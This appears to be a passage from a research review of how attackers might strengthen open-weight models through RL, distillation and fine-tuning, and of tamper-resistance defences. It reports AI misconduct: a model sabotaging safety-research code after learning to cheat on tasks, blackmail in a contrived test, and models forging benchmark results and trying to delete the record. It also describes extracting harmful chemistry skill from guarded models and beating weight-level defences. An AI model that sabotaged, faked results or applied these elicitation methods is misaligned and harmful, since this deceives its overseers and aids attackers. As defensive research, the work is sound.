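Later work has found the same thing in other models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small mathematics model got right only after RL. The model before RL solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass@256 fell by an average of half a point across five models after ordinary RL.

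The best-known contrary evidence is ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL widened the range of puzzles a model could solve, in areas where the original model did badly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*'s own experiment, a model with 4 billion weights never fully solved a puzzle from one artificial family in 128 attempts. After RL in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

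Even if RL can only reinforce successes, trainers can use it to teach a model tasks it can't yet do, for example by giving credit for partial solutions or starting with easier tasks. Cai and colleagues used a stronger model to write a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of what their models could do, and then applied RL. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the original models. Presumably the new ability came at least partly from the worked solutions, and RL made it reliable.

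Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a good explanation for why the two sides get different results. They pretrained tiny models from scratch on arithmetic puzzles with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had learned. RL on puzzles of familiar length made the models more reliable at those but didn't let them solve any new ones. RL on puzzles with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, also helped them with puzzles of 15 to 20 steps, which they could almost never solve before. So RL extended the models' ability only when the training problems were hard for them but still occasionally solvable.

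Most standard mathematics benchmarks cover material that appears many times in pretraining data, which may be why Yue's team found no expansion of capability on them. Zhang's result is less certain to apply to large models, because it came from artificial puzzles and models with only 100 million weights.

Tool use is closer to what a hacker would need. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. The hardest questions required the model to use the result of one search to decide on the next. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the RL version solved 81.

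This is thin evidence that RL expanded the model's ability, though Zhai's team takes it as proof. The RL version gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if RL had made no difference. On mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of the noise. The evidence that RL worked better than supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A version trained to imitate expert searches solved only 73 questions. The RL version solved nine that this version couldn't, and failed one that it could.

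### What this means for an attacker

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of RL depends on what the model can do beforehand, and distinguishes three cases. The model may already produce complete solutions occasionally, it may have all the necessary skills but be unable to combine them, or it may lack some of the skills. An attacker would face a different problem in each case.

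If a model already solves a task occasionally, RL can reduce the number of attempts it needs. This could matter a lot in hacking, because a model that needs hundreds of tries is of little use against a closely watched network, while one that succeeds on the second or third try might do real damage before anyone notices. Evaluators can estimate fairly well what RL could make routine in such cases by removing a model's refusals, running it hundreds of times on each task, and looking at the best results.

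An attacker can test a hacking tool by seeing whether it gets into the system, but in biology the attacker often can't tell which attempt was right. If a model gives 100 explanations for a failed experiment and one is correct, a novice has no quick way of finding it. Raising the share of correct answers from 1% to 60% would then help a novice almost as much as teaching the model something new, even if researchers classed it as elicitation. The sceptical view of RL is therefore less reassuring in biology than it sounds. But the attacker would need questions with known answers to train on, and the improvement would have to carry over to questions whose answers nobody has supplied.

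Testing a model repeatedly may miss a dangerous ability if the model has the separate skills but can't combine them. In Qu's experiments with artificial tasks, small models that reliably performed every step still failed to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, RL brought large gains. An evaluator who saw only failures before release could wrongly conclude that the ability was out of reach, when a few good examples would have been enough to teach the model to do it. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly reports that RL made a model much better at choosing and using problem-solving strategies, but that the strategies themselves came from earlier supervised training.

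A model that lacks a skill altogether has to learn it from another source, such as human experts or a stronger model. In Yue's experiments, distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve, including the part that RL had not raised. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that older open-weight models also became better at harmful scientific tasks after training on a leading model's apparently harmless answers. An attacker whose model lacks a skill therefore depends on access to expertise at least as much as on computing power.

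These distinctions help explain OpenAI's results. The company had already put gpt-oss through extensive RL before release, so the model may already have made much of the easy improvement. And because it never completed a cyber range without hints, RL that rewarded only complete success there would have had nothing to reinforce. By contrast, Normann's model started with a 41% success rate on its narrow task. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to 79%, and RL had to add only another 14 points.

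### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on marginal risk. Before any malicious fine-tuning, and when none of the models had a browser, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives the public of any benefits it would have brought.

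Tse and colleagues defend the use of marginal risk for this reason, and because it helps developers decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive checks for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models, and lighter checks for one well behind them. They admit that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

The result also depends on what help counts as already available to attackers. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals. Attackers could not download that version, so it stood in for what they might get from the public o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. That is a reasonable upper limit, but a real attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's monitoring. The release may therefore have added more to what attackers could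 do than the comparison with o3 suggests.

A more serious problem is that each release changes the baseline for the next. If a rule allows any model that adds no more than ε points to the ability of the best open-weight model, n releases can raise that ability by as much as nε without breaking the rule. Measurement error makes this worse. Some of OpenAI's tests have error margins of several points, so each developer in turn could honestly describe a small increase as "within noise".

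The danger can also grow faster than the test scores. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model's help gives a novice an 80% chance at each, the novice has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing the task. If four successive releases each raised the chance at every step by four percentage points, about the size of the lead that SecureBio measured over DeepSeek R1, the chance of completing the task would rise to 17%, then 28%, 43% and 66%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and a test score is not a novice's chance of success, but a series of modest improvements could plausibly have this effect.

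Wallace and colleagues concede that small steps could add up to dangerous abilities, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit because it does not change as rival models improve.

Once one developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, an absolute limit is less useful, because other developers add little safety by withholding models that are no more capable. The limit is most useful before that first release, when a comparison with existing models is likely to show only another small increase in capability. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review how much capabilities have risen across successive releases and adjust their release thresholds if necessary. Each developer would have to include its competitors' releases in that review as well as its own.

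## How the effects of training transfer from one task to another

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on one task changes how it handles others. For a small training step on task A, the effect on task B is roughly

ΔJ_B ≈ η ∇J_A · ∇J_B,

where J_A and J_B are the model's average scores on the two tasks and η is the size of the step. The dot product measures how far the two tasks call for the same changes to the weights. If it is positive, practice at A also improves B. If it is near zero, B stays as it was, and if it is negative, B gets worse. Nobody can work out the dot product for chemistry homework and chemical weapons by thinking about it, so researchers have to train models and see what happens.

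### Harmless subjects and harmful skill

Much dangerous knowledge is ordinary knowledge put to a bad use. For example, finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as closely intertwined, and they list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has passed as benign. There is some reason to think they can, because language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from the pieces of information that make it up. A filter that checks each document separately could miss dangerous knowledge that a model can piece together from several documents.

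The best measurements come from chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on harmless scientific material and tested them on eight tasks about making and handling chemical weapons. They started from versions that had already lost their refusals, so a better score could not come from greater willingness to answer. They reported the results as a share of the gap between the open-weight model and a stronger closed one:

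gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W).

Here W is the open-weight model's score before the training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If W is 2, F is 3 and S is 4, the training has recovered 50% of the gap between W and S.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless material from the part of chemistry closest to the weapons tasks recovered 34% of the gap. Material from the same branch of chemistry that was further from the practical work in the tasks recovered 29%. Biology recovered 17%, and two sets from another branch of chemistry recovered 11% and 7%. The answers in all these sets had a similar length and layout, so the model can't have gained most of its 34% by learning a more professional style.

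Harmless training can therefore produce harmful skill, but in this case the skill came mainly from training on closely related subjects. A developer that makes its model better at science in general may add little to the model's skill with chemical weapons, while a company that fine-tunes a model for a closely related industrial use might add more than it realises. The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful tasks are often the same until the person who has found a flaw decides what to do with it.

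When Kaunismaa's team trained the models on chemistry textbooks, the scores rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that the models gained a good deal from the quality of the answers they imitated, which came from a stronger model, and not just from the subject matter. The textbooks went no further than undergraduate level, though, so specialist literature could have a larger effect.

### Learning from a guarded model

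The chemistry experiment also tested whether a closed model's safeguards keep dangerous skill out of open-weight models, and found that they only partly do. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap after training only on answers that Claude's safeguards would have let through. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 25%. Models trained on their own answers gained little or nothing, so the improvement depended on a strong teacher.

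By limiting the attacker to harmless material, the safeguards reduced the gain by about a third. Openly harmful answers from the same teacher recovered 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for harmless answers. A stricter system, which screened requests and answers with separate classifiers, did no better. It refused more than 99.9% of the ordinary chemistry questions that the team first asked, which could seriously hinder honest chemists. But the team still collected enough harmless material to recover 49% of the gap, about the same as with an unguarded model of that generation (47%).

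These percentages depend heavily on how well the team could tell a good answer from a bad one. A common method, which counts the technical terms in an answer, detected only 10.5% of the mistakes the team had planted. The team's own method, in which a language model compared answers stage by stage, detected 51%. Its choices also matched those of human experts on 88% of pairs, though always choosing the longer answer would have matched on 72%. Nobody carried out any of the procedures. In chemistry a single wrong solvent can ruin the process, so a model that has recovered 39% of a gap in written quality may have recovered much less of the gap in practical usefulness, or none.

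A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading its answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. It was confused about the date and used blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the teacher that had written the example answers. For some small sets of requests, the traits disappeared when another teacher wrote the answers, but not when the requests were left out. These traits were habits, not scientific skills, but the result counts against the idea that a developer can judge what an answer will teach by reading it.

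Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that closed developers could vet customers who want advanced scientific help, and developers of open-weight models could test for this kind of improvement before release. They consider neither measure perfect. Testing before release has a particular limitation, because the teacher models keep improving afterward.

### New methods and old weights

People can get more out of a published model's weights as better teacher models are released. In the chemistry experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher and 71% with Claude Opus 4, a later model. Both figures are measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Llama overtook by a wide margin on one of the eight tasks. Each new model from Anthropic and from OpenAI was a better teacher than the company's previous one. Harmless answers from the later Claude even worked better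 than openly harmful ones from the earlier Claude, so progress at the leading developers outweighed the protection from their safeguards.

Reasoning training is an example from outside weapons research. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers learned to train them well only in late 2024 and early 2025. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released in September 2024, on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The fine-tuned Qwen solved 15 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition for talented school students, up from 8 before. Thirty problems is a small test, but other teams got similar or larger gains from models of the same age. An evaluator who tested Qwen at its release could not have measured this ability, because the method for drawing it out wasn't yet public.

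Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that RL mostly amplifies behaviour that a model learned in pretraining. If that is right, an old model's pretraining limits what improved RL methods can get out of it. Distillation can go beyond that limit, although a small model has less capacity for new material. In the chemistry experiment, the smallest model gained least.

Developers who test a model just before release are measuring a minimum, because later fine-tuning methods may make the model more capable. They could allow for this by requiring a wider margin between the model's score and the level they consider dangerous, but there is little evidence on how wide it should be. The problem may matter little while better open-weight models keep appearing, because an attacker would rather start from a new model than improve an old one. It would matter more if governments persuaded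 developers to stop publishing weights, because people could still use new methods to improve the models already in circulation.

### Exercises and real attacks

An attacker who wants a hacking tool would probably train a model on hacking exercises, because a computer can score them. It is much less certain that the skill would carry over to a real network. Each exercise contains a deliberate flaw, and the player knows at once that an attack has worked because it reveals hidden text. A real network may have no usable flaw, it may give no sign of progress, and people may be monitoring it.

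Exercises are a poor guide to performance in real attacks, if only because attacks have more steps. If each step independently works with probability p and all n steps must succeed, the chance of completing the attack is pⁿ, which falls as n grows.

| Chance that each step works | Exercise of 5 steps | Operation of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

An evaluator who sees a model score 77% on the exercises could easily overestimate the danger, since the model would nearly always fail at the long operation. The evaluator could also underestimate the danger of a rise from 77% to 95%, which takes the model from nearly always failing at such operations to completing most of them.

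Real agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its failed steps, the chance that a step works in the end is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c).

If an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99%. It does as well as an agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes and repairs none. Noticing a mistake and trying something else is a general skill, which a model can learn from office work or programming as well as from hacking. This fits OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, where training on hacking exercises added almost nothing because the model was weak at agent work generally. The agent that Normann's team trained did far better, but it had to complete only one short stage of an attack.

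Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other AI models and uncover hidden behaviour. In training, the hidden behaviour came from secret instructions that the researchers had given the target. After training, Haiku also did well against harder targets whose behaviour came from fine-tuning, and with a different set of tools. It scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0. An attacker would need the same sort of transfer from artificial targets to more realistic ones. But Haiku's job stayed the same throughout, failure had no consequences, and it was already a competent agent when the training began.

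Leading closed models can do in real systems what they do in exercises. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach them. We can't tell from the incident whether the agent gained that ability from practice on exercises or from general training. An experiment could separate the two by training one copy of an open-weight agent on security exercises and another on the same amount of ordinary agent work, then testing both on long simulated attacks unlike anything in the training. If the second copy did as well as the first, keeping hacking exercises away from attackers would achieve very little.

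### Why varied training should carry further

Some recent theory helps to explain when training produces general habits and when it produces tricks that work only on the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some of a model's traits become more common during RL. A trait can be anything that varies between the model's attempts at a task, such as whether it checks its work or flatters the user.

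*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In a simplified form that leaves out several features of real training, it becomes

ΔT ≈ η Cov(s, R).

T is the share of attempts that show the trait, s is 1 for an attempt that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't, and R is the reward. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts that show the trait get higher rewards on average than those that don't.

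Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming task and checks its work in four of them. Three of those four succeed, compared with two of the other six. If s is 1 when the model checks its work and 0 otherwise, and the reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then the average of s × R is 0.3, the average of s is 0.4 and the average of R is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Because it is positive, training will make checking more common, even though checking is not part of the scoring rule. If the model had never checked its work, s would always be 0 and so would the covariance. In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait unrelated to the scoring rule rose along with the quality of the answers, but a trait that no attempt showed could not change. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related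 "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the model's starting tendencies influence what RL strengthens.

Suppose a trainer divides 1,000 rounds of RL equally among several environments, which are separate sets of tasks with their own scoring rules. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, while a habit that works in all of them gets 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick gets 10 rounds and the habit still gets 1,000. Apollo Research's framework therefore predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The argument holds only if what a model learns in one environment affects its behaviour in the next.

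Bad strategies can spread in this way too. Working out what the grader rewards and supplying it works almost everywhere, as careful planning does. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises just as well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

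Experiments on real models give mixed support. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the closed model o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions with more RL more often chose what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published weights from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo may have had too little RL, or too little variety in it, for the effect to appear. Or the o3 result may depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

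If the theory is right, a model that an attacker trains on a few hundred similar exercises will probably learn mostly the tricks of those exercises. A varied set would work better, but it requires building many environments and writing scoring rules that the model can't cheat. Large developers employ many people to do this. The attacker doesn't have to repeat their work, though, because the weights a developer publishes already contain the general habits it trained for commercial reasons.

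### Narrow misconduct that spreads

Training a model to behave badly on one task can also make it behave badly on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of open questions the team selected, whereas it had given none before fine-tuning. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

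RL can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks where cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misconduct also increased. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although the training had not rewarded sabotage.

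A popular explanation is that the training changes what sort of character the model plays. Its pretraining data describes many kinds of people, and an assistant who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be a malicious character than a kind one. The same insecure code did no such damage when the examples presented it as educational, which supports this explanation because the assistant's apparent intention was different. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans, a co-author of the original paper, says that the character can change even if each training example looks harmless, since a model can combine small clues into a much broader character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more emphasis on the erosion of earlier safety training, but erosion alone would not easily explain the result with educational examples.

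Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to accept harmful requests, probably doesn't make the model betray the attacker using it. The training examples in the original experiment taught betrayal, so a model trained on them may also betray a criminal who wants an obedient tool. An attacker would instead use examples in which the assistant does exactly what the user asks. Betley's team compared their models with others that had only learned to accept harmful requests, and the two groups behaved differently.

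RL with a careless scoring rule is more likely to teach a model to fake its results. The forum post *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) mentions models that forged solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark and then tried to delete the record. Rosu and Wang had a milder version of the problem with their first scoring rules, under which their auditor learned to make up alarming findings. A criminal whose hacking tool reports successes that never happened has wasted the money spent on training it.

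Attackers could try the same remedies as legitimate developers. MacDiarmid's team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of its other misconduct disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer implied a bad character. Puria doubts that anyone can yet predict whether this remedy will work as intended, because it might strengthen the model's desire for reward and merely tie that desire to particular situations. Evans tried several remedies, including mixing in good examples and further corrective training, and warns that they may hide misalignment without removing it.

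Emergent misalignment probably threatens bystanders more than it hinders attackers. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model on badly written code, or downloads someone else's modified version, could end up with a model that behaves well in most conversations but badly in some. If the model is a programming assistant, the business may not think to test how it behaves outside programming.

### Comparing the evidence

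| Kind of transfer | Best evidence | Strength | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless subjects to harmful skill | Kaunismaa and colleagues: 34% of the gap recovered from the closest subject, 7–17% from more distant ones | Moderate for chemistry, little direct evidence elsewhere | Eight written tasks, with a language model as grader |
| Guarded closed models to open-weight models | Kaunismaa and colleagues: 39% of the gap recovered, or 71% with a newer teacher | Moderate | Better written answers may not work in a laboratory |
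| Later methods to older weights | Muennighoff and colleagues in mathematics; newer teachers in the chemistry experiment | Strong for mathematics, moderate for harmful skill | How much ability remains to be drawn out of old models |
| Exercises to real attacks | OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, with almost no gain; Rosu and Wang, with a clear gain in a different field | Weak | Nobody has cleanly separated hacking skill from general agent skill |
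| Narrow misconduct to broad misconduct | Betley and colleagues: about 20% misaligned answers; MacDiarmid and colleagues: sabotage in 12% of attempts | Strong that it happens, weak on what it means for attackers | Rates depend on the model, the questions and how the examples present the conduct |

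## Attempts to build models that resist harmful training

The developer of an open-weight model can protect it only before release. After that, attackers choose the data, the training method and how long to train. Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights by training models against simulated attacks, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them, and by disrupting the signal that reinforcement learning (RL) needs. Keeping knowledge out has held up best so far, though only in small models and only when the attacker can't supply the missing text.

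### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known early defence is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first scrambled the model's internal representation of texts related to weapons, so that it could no longer answer questions about them. Then they rehearsed attacks. In each round they simulated a short run of fine-tuning, measured how much of the knowledge came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, they minimised

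λ E[L_safe(A(θ))] + μ L_keep(θ).

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A on the original weights θ. L_safe is low if the attacked model still can't answer the dangerous questions, and L_keep is low if the released model behaves normally on everything else. λ and μ set the balance between the two. The first term is computed on the model after the attack, whereas ordinary safety training uses only the model as released.

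The team tested TAR on WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to test expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself dangerous. With four options, guessing gives 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while four other defences ended between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67% to 55%. It did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, 64% of harmful requests got through, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

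An average over 26 attacks overstates the strength of the defence, because a real attacker would keep only the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the TAR team's own code to repeat three of the original attacks on the published TAR model. They ran each attack five times, with the training data in a different random order each time. The original TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the result for the undefended model.

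RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful answers towards random noise, failed in the same way. The original code kept the data in a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result and the defence appeared to hold. If a single run has a 30% chance of breaking a defence, five independent runs have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of breaking it at least once, and the four extra runs cost an attacker very little.

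Qi and colleagues also found that the first published TAR model still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. It scored about 25% on the WMDP questions in their standard layout, but over 45% when the same questions were wrapped in the model's usual chat format, without any fine-tuning. The TAR team released a corrected version without this flaw, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored only 5% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, compared with 74% for the original Llama. The original evaluation had measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer fairly well even if it can no longer write a coherent solution.

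According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper at first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds. Qi's team asks developers to state exactly which kinds of tampering a defence withstands, and says a defence would still be useful if it only stopped honest customers from damaging a model's refusals by accident.

### Training for longer

Most later defences have the same weakness as TAR, because their designers had to assume some limit on the attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 of them. Most try to stop harmful training from working, for example by making refusals survive small disturbances to the weights. Others let the training work but make it wreck the model's general ability, so the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless. In both cases the developer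 prepares the weights for a limited disturbance or a short simulated attack, and nothing keeps the weights in that state after release.

To test this, the team applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ran the same harmful fine-tuning on each at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They trained the models for longer than most evaluations do, measuring harmfulness and usefulness along the way. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest strength, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the StrongREJECT scale, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

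"More harmful than at release" is a low bar, since the smallest increase was only 0.022 and the average was 0.372. Individual results at the highest strength show more variety than the headline suggests:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Usefulness | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.01 to 0.39 | Rose from 0.45 to 0.54 | A willing model with no loss of ability |
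| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.03 to 0.52 | Fell from 0.57 to 0.50 | A willing, slightly weaker model |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.36, ended at 0.24 | Fell from 0.46 to 0.26 | A model little better than guessing |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.07 | Fell from 0.43 to 0.38 | The attack failed |

Of the six defences, only VAA clearly stopped an attack. It trains the model to keep refusing after its weights are changed, concentrating on the examples the model handles worst. But even before any attack, VAA lowered Zephyr's usefulness score by about a third from its original 0.66. Similarly, TamperBench's tests of hardened Llama models found little protection except where the model had already lost much of its ability.

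Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one dataset, and their longest attack was short by the standards of a determined group. Both limits probably make the defences look stronger than they are. The team also did not test any of the methods, such as RepNoise, that work mainly by erasing harmful information from a finished model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If later training can't reliably suppress what a model knows, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

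The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept any that contained fewer than two of them. More than 90% of the text passed this check. One version of the filter removed all the rest. In another, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

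The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the WMDP biology questions. The team had to clean up those questions first, because a model could have scored 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On a version without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. One would expect this if later training, as with refusals, mostly hides knowledge that the model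 keeps.

Filtering harmful material out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using such material when it appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, prevented the models from using the abstracts, so the team combined it with filtering. No combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

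The team remarks that people can use a search engine themselves, so a model that only repeats search results adds little. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, because a novice who finds the right paper may not understand it or notice what it leaves out, and a capable model with broad knowledge of biology might explain both.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. When other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with crime can emerge from almost any text. O'Brien's team had less success with planting false information. Training on fabricated biology documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made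 them more familiar with the style of the subject.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, where it halved some of the biology data and saw no clear difference. The two results are compatible, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, a large model will probably still learn it from fifty. A larger model may also infer more of the missing information from the remaining data. The *Deep Ignorance* models, which weren't competitive with other models of their size or with the models that worry governments, were too small and too lightly trained to show whether this happens.

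Biological sequence models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences as language models learn from text, are harder to protect by filtering their training data. Some developers have left out sequences from dangerous viruses, but in studies of such models, further training partly restored the filtered abilities. An attacker may find these sequences easier to replace than expert prose because they are raw data that nobody has to write or explain. Still, a model that predicts viral sequences somewhat better is a long way from one that can design a working virus.

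Filtering also hurts honest users, since vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge. Modular training, which AE Studio and Anthropic worked on in 2026, is meant to avoid this by keeping risky knowledge in a removable part of the model. A developer could then publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for vetted customers, without pretraining two models. The published model would have the same weaknesses as a filtered one, because an attacker could still teach it the missing material or supply it in the prompt. It would also have to be free of risky knowledge that had leaked in from neighbouring subjects. The chemistry experiment, in which harmless material from a closely related subject improved weapons-related skill, suggests that the two parts would be hard to separate.

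### Disrupting reinforcement learning

Defences against supervised fine-tuning do little against RL. Feng and colleagues, who found that RL removes refusals with less damage than supervised fine-tuning, designed a defence for it called TokenBuncher. It works on the variety in a model's answers, which they measure by entropy. If the model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), the entropy is

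H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the model will produce that token almost every time.

In RL, a model learns nothing from a request when every attempt gets the same score, as happens if it always gives the same refusal. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient is no larger than a constant times √H, where H here is the average entropy over whole answers. Their defence therefore makes the model's safe answers to harmful requests vary as little as possible.

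The first version of the defence directly reduced variation in the model's answers to a fixed list of requests, and it gave only partial protection. After an RL attack, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave harmful answers to 42% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 79% without the defence. The model still gave varied answers to some requests that weren't on the list, and the attack exploited that variation. The final version defends against RL attacks by using RL to train the model on harmful requests, rewarding it more the less its answers vary, while a penalty keeps its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged.

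Low entropy alone might only delay an attacker. If the model complies in one attempt out of a thousand on average, a batch of eight attempts will almost certainly contain no compliant answer, but a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of containing at least one. TokenBuncher therefore also adds random noise to the probabilities of tokens that the model would hardly ever choose, which makes almost no difference in normal use. An RL attack has to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, which also amplifies the noise until the answers turn into nonsense.

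Across three models and four RL algorithms, TokenBuncher cut harmfulness scores after an attack by 52.4%, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP, two older defences. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.3%. The team also simulated an attacker who knows about the defence by changing the training settings, using moderately different requests and rewarding the model for more varied answers. They report that the protection held.

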